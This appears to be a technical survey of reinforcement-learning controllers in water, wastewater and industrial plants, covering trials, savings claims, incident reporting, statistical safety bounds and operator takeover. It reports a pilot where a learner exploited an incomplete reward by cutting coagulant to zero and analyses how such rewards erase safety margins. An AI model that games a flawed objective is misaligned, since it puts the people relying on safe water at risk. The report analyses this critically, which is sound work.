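Liu let a learner control the coagulant dose at the pilot plant, which draws the same river water as the town's main plant but sends its treated water to the drain. Every three seconds the learner could raise the dose, lower it or leave it alone, between 0 and 10 mL per minute. Its first reward was

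$$R = -d - 114.3\,\max(0,\ T - 0.3)$$

where *d* is the dose and *T* is the turbidity, or cloudiness, of the filtered water in standard units called NTU. Operators and engineers had given 0.3 NTU as the highest turbidity allowed.

The trial took place in the winter of 2021, when the river was so clean that turbidity stayed below the limit without any coagulant. In all five runs the learner cut the dose to zero, the best possible result under this reward. But coagulant also removes organic matter, which uses up free chlorine, and the reward did not account for chlorine. The team learned only later, from the plant's engineers and operators, that chlorine was important.

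The set-up would also have caused problems with dirtier water. Each learning episode ended when the plant stopped producing water, after about 20 minutes, which was too soon for a change in dose to affect the filtered water. Longer episodes alone would not have solved this, because half an hour contains 600 three-second decisions. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Liu used, a penalty 600 decisions later has about one four-hundredth of the weight of an immediate one.

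Liu then rewrote the reward so that turbidity penalties began at 0.1 NTU, to resemble the operators' practice, with an extra 5-point penalty for exceeding that threshold. The new reward penalized organic matter in a similar way, as a rough substitute for measuring chlorine. It also cut the penalty for using coagulant to a tenth of its former level.

The new task was much harder. When the learner made a decision every three seconds, it showed no improvement in a single 10-hour run. With a decision every three minutes, the reward rose, but Liu warns that this could be luck or cleaner river water. Neither version had a baseline. One proposal was to copy the operators' doses from the main plant to the pilot. Alternating those with the learner's doses would have allowed a comparison like the one in the Trane trials.

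### How a safety margin disappears

A hypothetical year illustrates how the two rewards affect the operators' buffer. Jar tests on ordinary days suggest 4 mL per minute, but operators always add 6. On three days, a storm dirties the river between tests. The penalties below come from applying each formula once a day and leave out organic matter.

| | 6 mL per minute | 4 mL per minute |
|---|---|---|
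| Turbidity on 362 ordinary days | 0.05 NTU | 0.08 NTU |
| Turbidity on 3 storm days | 0.25 NTU | 0.60 NTU |
| Yearly penalty, first reward | 2,190 | 1,563 |
| Yearly penalty, second reward | 284 | 328 |

The operators' records contain no violations because the buffer prevented them all. They also contain no storm day at 4 mL per minute, so they don't show what the buffer was for. In a learner's training data, a third of the coagulant would appear to do nothing. A 30-day trial of the smaller dose would probably appear to confirm this, since it has a 78% chance of including no storms if they occur at random.

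Under the first reward, even a learner given the whole table would drop the buffer and choose 4 mL per minute, because a year of cheaper dosing outweighs three days of water at twice the permitted turbidity. The second reward narrowly favours the operators' dose. If each storm lasted six hours instead of a whole day, the totals would be 235 and 191, and the second reward would also favour the smaller dose. When a penalty for breaking a health limit is added to a running total, savings at other times can offset it, and they always will if violations are rare enough.

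Liu makes a reasonable case that a learned controller needs less of a buffer. Operators add the buffer partly because jar tests are infrequent, and software that reads the incoming turbidity could raise the dose as soon as a storm arrives. The saving would then come from faster reactions, with no loss of safety. But the controller finds out whether the higher dose was enough only half an hour later, when some of the water has passed the filter, so it still needs some buffer for that half hour.

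### From the pilot to the town's water

RL Core Technologies, an Edmonton company, now sells a learned controller for such plants. Its chief executive, Martha White, belongs to the same university group. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the company's software was controlling Drayton Valley's treatment plant, adjusting the chemicals and the frequency of backwashing.

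RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports 13% lower chemical costs with the controller than with operators' dosing in 2025. The plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* adds that backwashing wasted 15% less water, but it does not give the length of the trial or the method of comparison. Both Alberta Municipalities and Alberta Innovates, a funder, call the project a pilot. Alberta Innovates hoped the system would later move to the main plant, so it is unclear how much of the evidence comes from water that people drank.

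The 13% cut in dose could come from faster responses, a smaller buffer or both. If operators had been adding 20% to the jar-test dose, a 13% cut would leave a buffer of about 4%. Only turbidity and chlorine measurements during storms could show whether the plant was as safe as before.

The results of RL Core's work in Edmonton are less clear. The company reports 47% less chemical use in odour scrubbers at the utility EPCOR, while Alberta Enterprise, an investor, reports a 25% reduction in chemical cost at the city's Gold Bar wastewater plant. The figures may cover different periods or measures. Amii, the Alberta machine-learning institute, says the system is active in three water and wastewater plants, with human oversight.

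The university group's published research still concerns prediction. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used recorded data to build a simulator of the Drayton Valley pilot, so that they could determine in advance how quickly a predictor should adapt once in service. The simulator continues from any situation by finding similar moments in the logs. Slow adaptation worked well in the first test, a week after the training data ended, but did worse in tests one and three months later. The simulator correctly suggested that some adaptation would be necessary, but it could not reproduce the changes of a particular month. A full year of data was not clearly better than one week, since it improved the simulated temperature but made the simulated turbidity worse.

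### Automatic dosing in South Korea

The largest rollout is in South Korea, where the state water company K-water started with a plant at Hwaseong that can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) describes a visit there. A pilot ran from January 2021 to April 2022, and full operation followed. Staff now have minimal involvement in setting chemical doses, though the plant still employs 25 people.

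Shin, who works for K-water, reports that the software controls eight processes, from water intake to ozone treatment, and updates its predictions every one to five minutes. It learns from one to three years of plant data, sorts the incoming water into ten types and has separate models for ordinary water, high turbidity, heavy rain and algae, so that the many calm days don't outweigh the few stormy ones in training. Separate models don't help with storms that are missing from the data, however, and three years of records have a 73% chance of containing no once-in-ten-years event.

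The dosing models predict an injection rate from past data. Huang, Chen and colleagues write in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* that most learned dosing systems imitate human judgements, which vary from one operator to another. If Hwaseong's models do the same, they would tend to preserve the operators' buffer and any habit of overdosing. That would make them safer than a learner rewarded for saving coagulant, but limit how much they can save.

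Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports that the plant cut chemical use by 14% and power use by 10%. Shin reports a 4% cut in chemical use for an early version of the system in 2019 and 2020. Neither source gives the baseline for these reductions. Shin also lists savings of $6.79 million a year, of which 46% comes from cheaper equipment inspections and 29% from chemicals. Blue Dot Network gives a similar total, but as a projection for expanding the system to 43 plants.

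Other Korean waterworks are automating the same decision. The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* reports that Daejeon scheduled full operation at one plant from May 2025. The same newspaper's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a more cautious design demonstrated by a national research institute. Seven models predict the best dose every hour, and a virtual copy of the plant tests it before the real plant uses it. The test could catch a dose that is plainly too low if the virtual plant responds to storms as the real one does.

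### Aeration savings and their baselines

Wastewater plants have reported larger savings. In Rennes, France, a controller from Purecontrol sent new aeration setpoints every minute after a three-month learning phase. Isle Utilities' *Cutting Wastewater GHGs* reports electricity savings of about 20%. Isle organised the trial, and does not state the baseline period or how long the trial ran. The Rennes utility has since extended the contract to 2028 and added two more plants, which suggests it was satisfied.

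In *Real-scale demonstration of digital twins-based aeration control policy optimization*, Heo, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested a controller on a full-scale process that treats about 400 cubic metres of nitrogen-rich wastewater a day. They derived its policy from a mathematical model of the process instead of from operators' records. The controller kept the ratio of nitrite to ammonium at its target of 1.1 and used 16.7% less electricity.

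The highest figure, a 37.2% reduction in the blowers' energy use, comes from an in-house test by the South Korean company SK ecoplant. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports that the test began in February at a plant that treats up to 70,000 cubic metres a day, and that the new software acts without operators, whereas the earlier version only advised them. Wastewater warms up between winter and summer, which changes how fast the bacteria work and how easily oxygen dissolves, so a simple comparison with the preceding winter would mix the season's effect with the software's.

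Many plants hold the oxygen in their tanks at a fixed level, whatever the load. In *Energy-Saving by an FF-FB Control Strategy Using Ammonia as an Indicator*, Zhan and Ikehata used conventional control to adjust the air to the measured ammonium, which took 19.4% less air than a fixed oxygen setpoint of 2.0 mg per litre. A learned controller that saves 20% against a fixed setpoint may therefore be no better than a conventional upgrade.

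Learned controllers could remove operators' safety margins in these plants too. Extra air on a quiet night helps keep the plant within its permit limit if a surge of sewage arrives in the morning, but in the records it looks like wasted electricity.

### Pump scheduling and other work in simulation

Pump scheduling looks well suited to learning, because storage tanks let a utility pump when electricity is cheap, but the research covers mostly simulated networks. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) offers a simulator and three years of minute-by-minute records of human operation. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) trained a policy to recommend pump and valve settings for the next 24 hours, using a utility's data from 2019 to 2023. The policy ran only in a learned simulation of the utility's real network, which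 has six reservoirs and 18 demand zones. K-water schedules pumps with AI in working plants, but Shin gives only a total for electricity savings.

For aeration, *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a learned simulator that lets operators compare plans for the next 12 to 36 hours. The simulator doesn't choose a plan or control the blowers. *Intelligent Control of Wastewater Treatment using Model Predictive Control & Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a master's thesis, tested its controller in simulated dry, rainy and stormy weather.

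### The conditions that utilities set

Utilities and their suppliers, rather than water regulators, set the conditions reported for these projects. In Rennes, the parties agreed on success criteria before the trial, and the controller had to keep the outflow within its compliance limits. Saving money can conflict with cutting emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that the treatment process releases, and the utility kept the choice between these aims rather than leaving it to the software.

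At Drayton Valley, according to Hemmadi, the software runs on servers at the plant, and operators set the range within which it may change each setting. The range is an action constraint, so the software can be guaranteed to stay within it. Whether the range protects the operators' buffer depends on its minimum. In the invented year above, a fixed minimum of 3 mL per minute would have allowed the cut from 6 to 4. A minimum set 50% above the latest jar test result would have kept the dose at 6, and the controller could have saved coagulant only after the operators decided that a smaller buffer was safe.

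## Failures, operator takeover and what an accident-free record shows

No accident report, incident database or trade publication appears to describe a learned controller causing serious harm at an industrial plant. The known problems did little or no damage. In the Trane trials, contradictory limits sometimes left the controller with no permitted action. On the 22-server testbed, two rival methods let the air get too warm. At the Drayton Valley pilot plant, a learned controller stopped dosing coagulant, but the treated water went to the drain.

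All of these problems became public because researchers described them in their own papers. The companies behind the commercial controllers at Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Kawasaki have announced no comparable problems, either because none happened or because the companies saw no reason to publish them.

The closest database entry is the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). It describes how security researchers at Forescout used the AI model Claude to adapt attack code from one industrial controller to another, and accidentally destroyed the hardware. Claude helped write the code but wasn't controlling a plant.

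Plants without learned controllers also have serious accidents. On 4 June 2025, flammable gas flowed back into a furnace at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, and exploded. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (Hale, 2026) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board traced the explosion to valves opening inadvertently. Fifteen employees had to leave the area, and Shell estimated the damage at $95 million. Explosions like this are so rare at any one plant that a field trial could not show whether a new controller makes them more or less likely.

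### Why an incident could go unrecorded

AI incident databases depend mainly on news reports and volunteers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two such databases, the AI Incident Database (657 incidents in May 2024) and AIAAIC (905). Reporting to either is voluntary and unrewarded. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Media, entertainment, sport and the arts made up 21% of the incidents in AIAAIC, and no process industry was among its seven largest sectors.

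MIT's classification of the AI Incident Database attributes about half of recently reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images. Many people see a fake video, but hardly anyone outside a building notices when its chillers waste power overnight. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage miss incidents the media don't report.

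Incident definitions also exclude some useful cases. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it caused harm or infringed someone's rights. If a learned controller overheated a reactor and the safety instrumented system shut the reactor down in time, the event might not qualify, although other plant owners would want to know about it. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but someone has to submit them.

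Industry has no good system for reporting AI failures. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that companies have no clear channel for sharing AI safety problems and that it is unclear which incidents they should report. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) links voluntary, general-purpose databases to under-reporting in critical infrastructure. RISI, a public register of industrial control-system incidents, would suit such cases, but it was last updated in January 2015, before Google's advisory system went into service.

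If each disturbance had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 5% chance that 28 could happen without any becoming public. A major explosion is much harder to hide, so the absence of reports is better evidence against disasters than against spoiled batches, unplanned shutdowns or near misses.

### Project Bonsai and the National Grid talks

Project Bonsai was a Microsoft service for training controllers for industrial equipment, designed for engineers without a background in AI. The chemical company SCG was an early customer. In February 2023, Redmondmag's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (2023) relayed a report that Microsoft had laid off a team of about 100 people, known internally as Project Bonsai, about four months after forming it. Binance's *Microsoft to shut down AI based drone simulation software Airsim* (2023), a reposted news item, gives 19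 October 2023 as the date Microsoft stopped supporting the Bonsai platform.

These accounts of Bonsai's closure don't attribute it to an accident or poor control. OnMSFT's *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* (2023) treats it as part of a retreat from the "industrial metaverse", which also ended Airsim, an aircraft simulator. Greener's *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* quotes a company statement about Airsim, which said Microsoft was proud of the project's impact and would keep investing in its Azure cloud platform and other AI work. Microsoft's reason for ending Bonsai therefore remains undocumented.

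Learned controllers need revision when equipment changes, so a plant owner whose supplier has withdrawn the product or left the market may have to return to the fallback permanently. The fallback then has to run the plant every day, after years in which it may have run only during faults.

DeepMind's talks with National Grid, which runs the electricity transmission network in England and Wales, provide even less evidence about safety. ITPro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid* reported that the aim was to apply the technology from Google's data centres to the country's energy supply. City A.M.'s *Google’s DeepMind is in talks with National Grid to apply artificial intelligence* quoted National Grid as saying it was in the "very early stages" of looking at the idea. No control project appears to have followed, and neither company appears to have explained why. National Grid has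 since worked with other partners on a different task, getting AI data centres to cut their electricity demand when the grid is under stress.

### What zero events can rule out

A period without accidents does limit how dangerous a controller can plausibly be. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

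$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

| Record without an event | Hours | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direct-control run at Yokkaichi | 840 | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 31 |
| Server rooms at the Chinese data centre | 2,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 13 |
| Four years of uninterrupted operation | 35,000 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 |
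| 34 years of uninterrupted operation | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.09 |

The upper bound is the highest event rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. A controller that causes one event in ten years has a 98% chance of running for 2,000 hours without one, and a controller that causes three a year still has a 50% chance, so an owner can't tell from 2,000 clean hours which of the two is running the plant.

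Engineers grade protective equipment by safety integrity level. At the lowest level, a protective function that operates continuously may have between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or one every 11 to 114 years, roughly. After 2,000 hours without an event, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 150 times the 10⁻⁵ limit. Lowering it to 10⁻⁵ would take 34 years without an event.

A perfect controller with the same number of operating hours would have the same upper bound, so this gap does not show that learned controllers are dangerous. It does mean that an owner cannot rely on the operating record alone to protect people and needs separate equipment for that. Suppose a controller pushed a plant past a dangerous limit 13 times a year, and a separate shutdown system failed to respond once in every 1,000 cases. Both would fail together about once in 76 years, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ times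 an hour. Engineers can test the shutdown system deliberately instead of waiting decades for evidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the controller and the shutdown system fail independently. If both rely on the same temperature sensor and it reads too low, the controller may overheat the process while the shutdown system does nothing. The shutdown system also doesn't improve the controller, so a plant that shuts down 13 times a year may be safe and still perform much worse than it did under its operators.

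Accident-free hours are even weaker evidence if they don't include difficult conditions. The 840 hours at Yokkaichi were all in January and February, so they included no summer operation. People could also have intervened during those hours, so the upper bound applies to the controller and those people together. The type of event also differs between sites. In the server rooms it was a temperature violation, which is far less serious than an explosion.

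Pooling records from a hundred plants would yield 300,000 hours in about four months, but the total would mean little if the plants' equipment and policies differed. Retraining raises the same problem at a single plant. In the Trane trials, the team retrained the networks daily, so no version had more than about a day's record.

A record with no events is also a poor test of whether a controller does no worse than the operators. If operators average two unplanned shutdowns a year, the controller must run for 18 months without one to bring the upper bound on its shutdown rate down to two a year. A controller exactly as good as the operators has only a 5% chance of running that long without a shutdown. Comparing the number of shutdowns over several years would be fairer, but few owners would wait that long.

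### Bainbridge's argument about takeover

Many plants rely on an operator to take over when the controller fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes this job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who must then handle the most difficult situations with little practice.

Operators' manual skill fades first. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. After a long period of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. If the temperature swings after such an operator takes over, they have to work out whether the equipment is faulty or their last adjustment was too large.

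Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm immediately does not have that time. Operators find it harder to recall knowledge of unusual faults if they have not used it for years, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice.

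Operators can't be relied on to watch the controller continuously. Bainbridge cites earlier experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators who are made to write down readings can still copy the numbers without noticing what they are.

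A good controller can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a heat exchanger slowly clogs and the controller opens the steam valve a little further each week. The temperature stays on target until the valve is fully open, then starts to fall. The operator takes over a plant with no spare heating capacity, although the temperature looked normal the day before. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems also monitor unusual movements in what they control. In this example, an alarm on the valve's position would give weeks of warning.

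Bainbridge argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. A learned controller that searches 100,000 candidate actions every five minutes doesn't meet that condition. Operators can judge whether the chosen settings look acceptable, but the useful settings may be ones they would never have thought of, as at Yokkaichi.

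Bainbridge's paper combines reasoning with earlier studies and doesn't measure how often takeovers fail. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the problems persisted in its case studies, but acknowledged that published cases can't show how widespread they are. The argument also applies less to plants that fall back on written rules, such as a chiller plant's old operating sequence, because rules don't deteriorate from disuse as an operator's skills can. Someone still has to diagnose a fault the rules can't handle.

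At Yokkaichi, operators take over if the AI controller fails. When they adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, they had about 35,000 chances to practise a year, shared among the shifts. Under continuous AI control they have almost none. At Dingzhou, operators' adjustments to steam temperature fell by over 98%, so an operator who once made 50 adjustments a day would now make at most one. Both companies can reasonably count this as a success, but it leaves operators with little practice at a task they would have to resume if the controller failed.

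### Experiments with AI advice in control rooms

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had alarms and on-screen procedures. The other had the same screens plus a box that named the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm, and recommended a response. The study reports 47 participants, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

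Each participant faced three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so the participant had to reduce the pump's power in the meantime. The third began with a cooling fault that the participant couldn't repair from the control room. While a field operator worked on it, the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating amid a flood of alarms.

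The advice came from two models. A decision model, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physics, identified the fault and gave a range for the correct setting. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then proposed an exact value. The screen showed this value if it fell within the range, and otherwise showed only the range. For example, if the range for a valve opening was 40–50% and the policy proposed 60%, the participant would see only 40–50%.

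| Measure | Group with AI advice compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Reaction and recovery times | Shorter |
| Accuracy in following procedures | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Reported task load | Lower |
| Situational awareness | Lower |
| Overall performance score | Lower |
| Final outcomes for the plant | Nearly the same |

Situational awareness means knowing what the plant is doing and what is likely to happen next. The abstract reports that it increased, but the detailed results put it lower in the group with AI advice. The overall performance score is also hard to interpret, because the methods section bases it on recovery time, which was shorter with the advice, while the results section describes it as a measure of how correctly participants stabilised the plant. The plant outcomes are easier to interpret. They were similar in both groups, which suggests that faster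 reactions did not bring a clear safety benefit.

Eye-tracking showed that during critical alarms, participants with the suggestion box focused on it more than on the full procedure, which supports the idea that advice changes what people look at. In the alarm flood, Abbas and colleagues found that participants had difficulty recovering the plant and following the recommended values precisely. Within the AI group, those who stayed closer to the recommended values recovered faster and had higher awareness, but this doesn't prove that following the advice caused either result. More capable participants may have been better at following the values as well as at recovering the plant and staying aware.

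Abbas and colleagues summarise an earlier nuclear study with more favourable results. In it, 32 graduate students used a decision-support system to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system cut errors and decision time by 25% each and reduced mental workload. The task was narrower, since choosing the right procedure is only the first part of recovering a plant. Bainbridge had cited a 1980 experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

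*Managing the unexpected* (2025) uses a more detailed design on a similar simulated plant. It divides participants into four groups of 23, with support ranging from an unsorted alarm system to AI advice, so the effect of AI can be separated from the effect of better alarms or on-screen procedures. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25.

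Such experiments show how AI advice affects people who are already controlling the plant by hand, but not how well someone takes over suddenly after watching a closed-loop controller for a year. Students also lack the skills that experienced operators might lose. A direct test would take experienced operators, let half of them supervise a learned controller for several months while the rest kept working manually, and then give both groups the same faults on a simulator. No published study appears to have done this for learned control of an industrial plant.

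### How the baseline ages

An owner usually measures the baseline once, before the learned controller takes over. The plant then changes and the operators lose practice, so the baseline may describe a way of running the plant that no longer exists. Invented steam figures for one distillation column illustrate the problem. The 2026 figures for practised operators show how much steam they would use if they still ran the column.

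| Situation | Practised operators | Learned controller | Apparent saving against 2022 | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, at handover | 10.0 t/h | 9.0 t/h | 10% | 10% |
| 2026, column fouled | 10.8 t/h | 9.7 t/h | 3% | 10% |
| 2026, new heat exchanger and a poorly adapted controller | 8.5 t/h | 8.5 t/h | 15% | 0% |

In the fouled column, the controller is as useful as before but appears to have lost most of its advantage. With the new heat exchanger, the controller appears better than in 2022, although it now saves nothing. An owner can't detect either error without someone who can still run the column well by hand.

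Having today's operators run the plant for a week would not fully solve this. If they are out of practice and use 9.5 tonnes an hour after the heat exchanger upgrade, the controller's 8.5 looks like an 11% saving. But the comparison has become easier because the operators have become worse, not because the controller has improved. "No worse than the operators" is therefore a weaker promise after five years of automation than on the first day.

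Once the learned controller runs the plant, it becomes the behaviour policy, and new records mostly show the results of its choices. A method such as SPIBB, which falls back on the behaviour policy where data are scarce, would then copy the earlier learned policy instead of the operators. The new records are also likely to contain less human variability, which *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls an "indispensable asset".

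Repeated updates can also weaken a guarantee of doing no worse than the original operators. Suppose each monthly update is guaranteed to perform at most 1% worse than the previous policy. After twelve updates, performance could be 11% below the operators' level even if every update met its guarantee. If each guarantee also has a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve fails is 46%. Comparing every update with the original baseline would avoid the gradual loss, but the plant may have changed too much for that baseline to be usable.

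### Keeping the fallback usable

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. One hour in each eight-hour shift is 12.5% of the year. If the learned controller saves 10% of the energy, the owner would lose about 1.25 percentage points of that saving. Such short periods keep operators in practice but are poor for measuring performance, because the effects of earlier control carry over after each handover.

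A full day of manual control every two weeks would lose less, about 0.7 percentage points, and would provide 26 days of new comparison data a year. With five crews sharing three shifts a day, each crew would get about 16 practice shifts a year. The owner should fix the days in advance, because operators who choose them may prefer calm days, which would make manual control look better and provide little practice with difficult conditions. Where manual operation would be risky, the owner could limit it to the range that the existing safeguards allow.

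Simulators let operators practise handling faults that nobody would cause on purpose. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator was enough to teach a plant's basic behaviour, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Plants that train their controllers in simulation, as Yokkaichi did, could use the same model to train operators. But if the model misrepresents how the column responds to heat, the controller and the operators who take over from it will both learn the same mistake. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators need to practise general ways of diagnosing problems as well as responses to particular faults.

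Automatic shutdown is the simplest remedy where stopping is cheap and safe, so it suits a single pump better than a refinery unit or a town's drinking-water plant. Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response whatever it costs, because no amount of practice gives a person enough time to respond. When a failure develops over several minutes, a person may be able to work out what is wrong before acting.

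Abbas and colleagues propose software that uses the plant's data and the operator's actions to predict whether the operator is likely to fail, and then offers to automate part of the recovery. This could help an overloaded operator in an alarm flood. It would also remove some of the few difficult situations that still give operators practice, and it would be of little use if the learned controller had caused the problem.

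There is little evidence for these remedies at plants with learned controllers. Bainbridge supported manual practice and simulators with reasoning and with research on older automation. No owner of a learned controller appears to have published how well operators take over after months of automatic running, or whether regular manual shifts help. An owner could start by timing operators in unannounced takeover exercises on a simulator, first before the controller goes into service and then every year.

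## What owners, standards bodies and regulators accept

Trials and operating records can't resolve every uncertainty about a learned controller, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Owners decide whether the controller performs well enough to keep, usually by comparing it with past operation. Standards bodies and regulators decide which safeguards must protect people when a controller fails. They mostly base their rules on the harm a failure could do, regardless of the plant's record under its operators.

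### Acceptance tests

Buyers of control equipment normally test it at the supplier's factory and again after installation. In the second test, called a site acceptance test, engineers check that each sensor reads correctly, that each command reaches the right valve and that the alarms work. A written specification sets the required result for every check, such as a valve closing within ten seconds.

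Nobody can write such a specification for a learned policy, because the policy is supposed to find the best setpoint for each situation. Engineers can still test the system around the policy. They can unplug the data link, freeze a sensor at one value or inject a command beyond a limit, then time the fallback's response. These tests can show whether the software enforces its action constraints. They provide little evidence about state constraints, because a few days on site include only a few kinds of weather and load.

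*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to more realistic systems, including real control hardware, and finally to the live plant. The agencies also advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. In the Oak Ridge research building, published operating rules had delivered most of the saving without any learning.

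The guidance gives a fictional example in which a company considers using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator. Success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, all measured against the company's own past performance. The safety and security requirements are separate and don't use that baseline. For example, false alarms must be rare enough not to tire the operators.

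### Performance contracts and adjusted baselines

In a performance contract, the supplier guarantees a saving and pays the owner for any shortfall. The parties need to agree on how much energy the plant would have used without the new controller, which nobody can measure directly. Many contracts follow the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), which defines the saving as

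$$S = E_{base} - E_{new} \pm A_{routine} \pm A_{non\text{-}routine}$$

Here *E* is measured energy before and after the change. Routine adjustments *A* cover things both sides expect to vary, such as the weather. Non-routine adjustments cover events they did not expect, such as a new wing.

Suppose a cooling plant used 10,000 MWh in the year before the learned controller was installed and 9,600 MWh in the year after. The later year was hotter, and a model fitted to the earlier year estimates that the old rules would have used 10,500 MWh. The adjusted saving is therefore 900 MWh instead of 400. If the supplier guaranteed 1,000 MWh, it owes the owner for 100 MWh, or 10,000 euros at 100 euros per MWh. But if a tenant installed equipment that added 300 MWh to the plant's use in the later year, the saving becomes 1,200 MWh and the supplier owes nothing. The payment then depends on an estimate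 of how much energy the tenant's equipment added, and the two sides can easily disagree about that.

The adjustment model can also suffer from distribution shift. If the earlier year never got hotter than 33 °C, the model must extrapolate to estimate what the old rules would have used at 38 °C. Where staff can easily switch a measure on and off, the protocol lets them avoid much of this problem by comparing neighbouring periods with and without the measure, as in the Trane trials.

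ASHRAE's Guideline 14, a companion document on the statistics, offers a route that requires the uncertainty of the saving, at 68% confidence, to be less than half the saving. If errors are normally distributed, the saving must be more than two standard errors above zero, so a controller that saves nothing would pass only about 2% of the time. The size of the saving can still be very uncertain. If a reported saving of 9% only just passes, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 18%.

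A contract of this kind compensates the owner for poor performance but does not prevent it, and it covers only what the parties chose to measure. A supplier paid by the megawatt-hour has no financial reason to avoid an extra shutdown unless the contract puts a price on them. The wastewater trial at Rennes, for example, also held the controller to compliance limits on the outflow.

CISA and its partners suggest further terms. The supplier should disclose how its product uses AI, where the models run and whether they need a constant internet connection. It should warn customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The owner's operators should control when AI features are on. The duty to warn would help where incident databases fall short, because a supplier with many customers may learn of a fault long before most of them do.

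Some insurers sell energy savings insurance, which pays if a project saves less than the supplier promised. It measures savings against the same adjusted baseline as the contract, so it misses whatever the contract misses. Property insurance policies commonly require owners to report changes that materially affect the risk, and putting a furnace or reactor under a learned controller could be such a change.

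### A worked test of "no worse"

Suppose a plant alternates daily between its old rules and a learned controller for 90 days. After adjustment for weather and load, daily energy use still varies with a standard deviation of 12%. The learned controller uses 9% less on average. If the days are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two 45-day averages is

$$12\% \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{45}+\tfrac{1}{45}} \approx 2.5\%$$

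The one-sided 95% lower bound on the saving is about 4.8%, which is 1.645 standard errors below the measured saving. This is above zero, so an owner can accept the controller if they require only that it use no more energy than the rules do.

A controller that is exactly as good as the rules is much less likely to pass. Its measured saving varies around zero, so the lower bound is above zero in only 5% of trials. Even if the owner accepted any controller whose lower bound was above −2%, an equally good controller would still fail four trials out of five. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take about 445 days under each controller, or nearly two and a half years in total. A trial of a few months can therefore rarely confirm that a controller is no worse than the rules, although it can confirm that one is clearly better.

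A hot spell or a fouled filter affects many days in a row, so real days are not independent. Suppose the plant runs one controller for 45 days and then the other for 45, and each day's deviation has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's. Each 45-day run then carries about as much information as 15 independent days. The standard error rises to 4.4%, and the lower bound falls to 1.8%.

Daily alternation removes much of this error, but it helps less when the saving itself depends on the weather. A controller might save 15% in cool spells and 3% in hot ones. If each spell lasts about ten days, a 90-day trial contains only about nine, so the average saving depends heavily on how many were cool.

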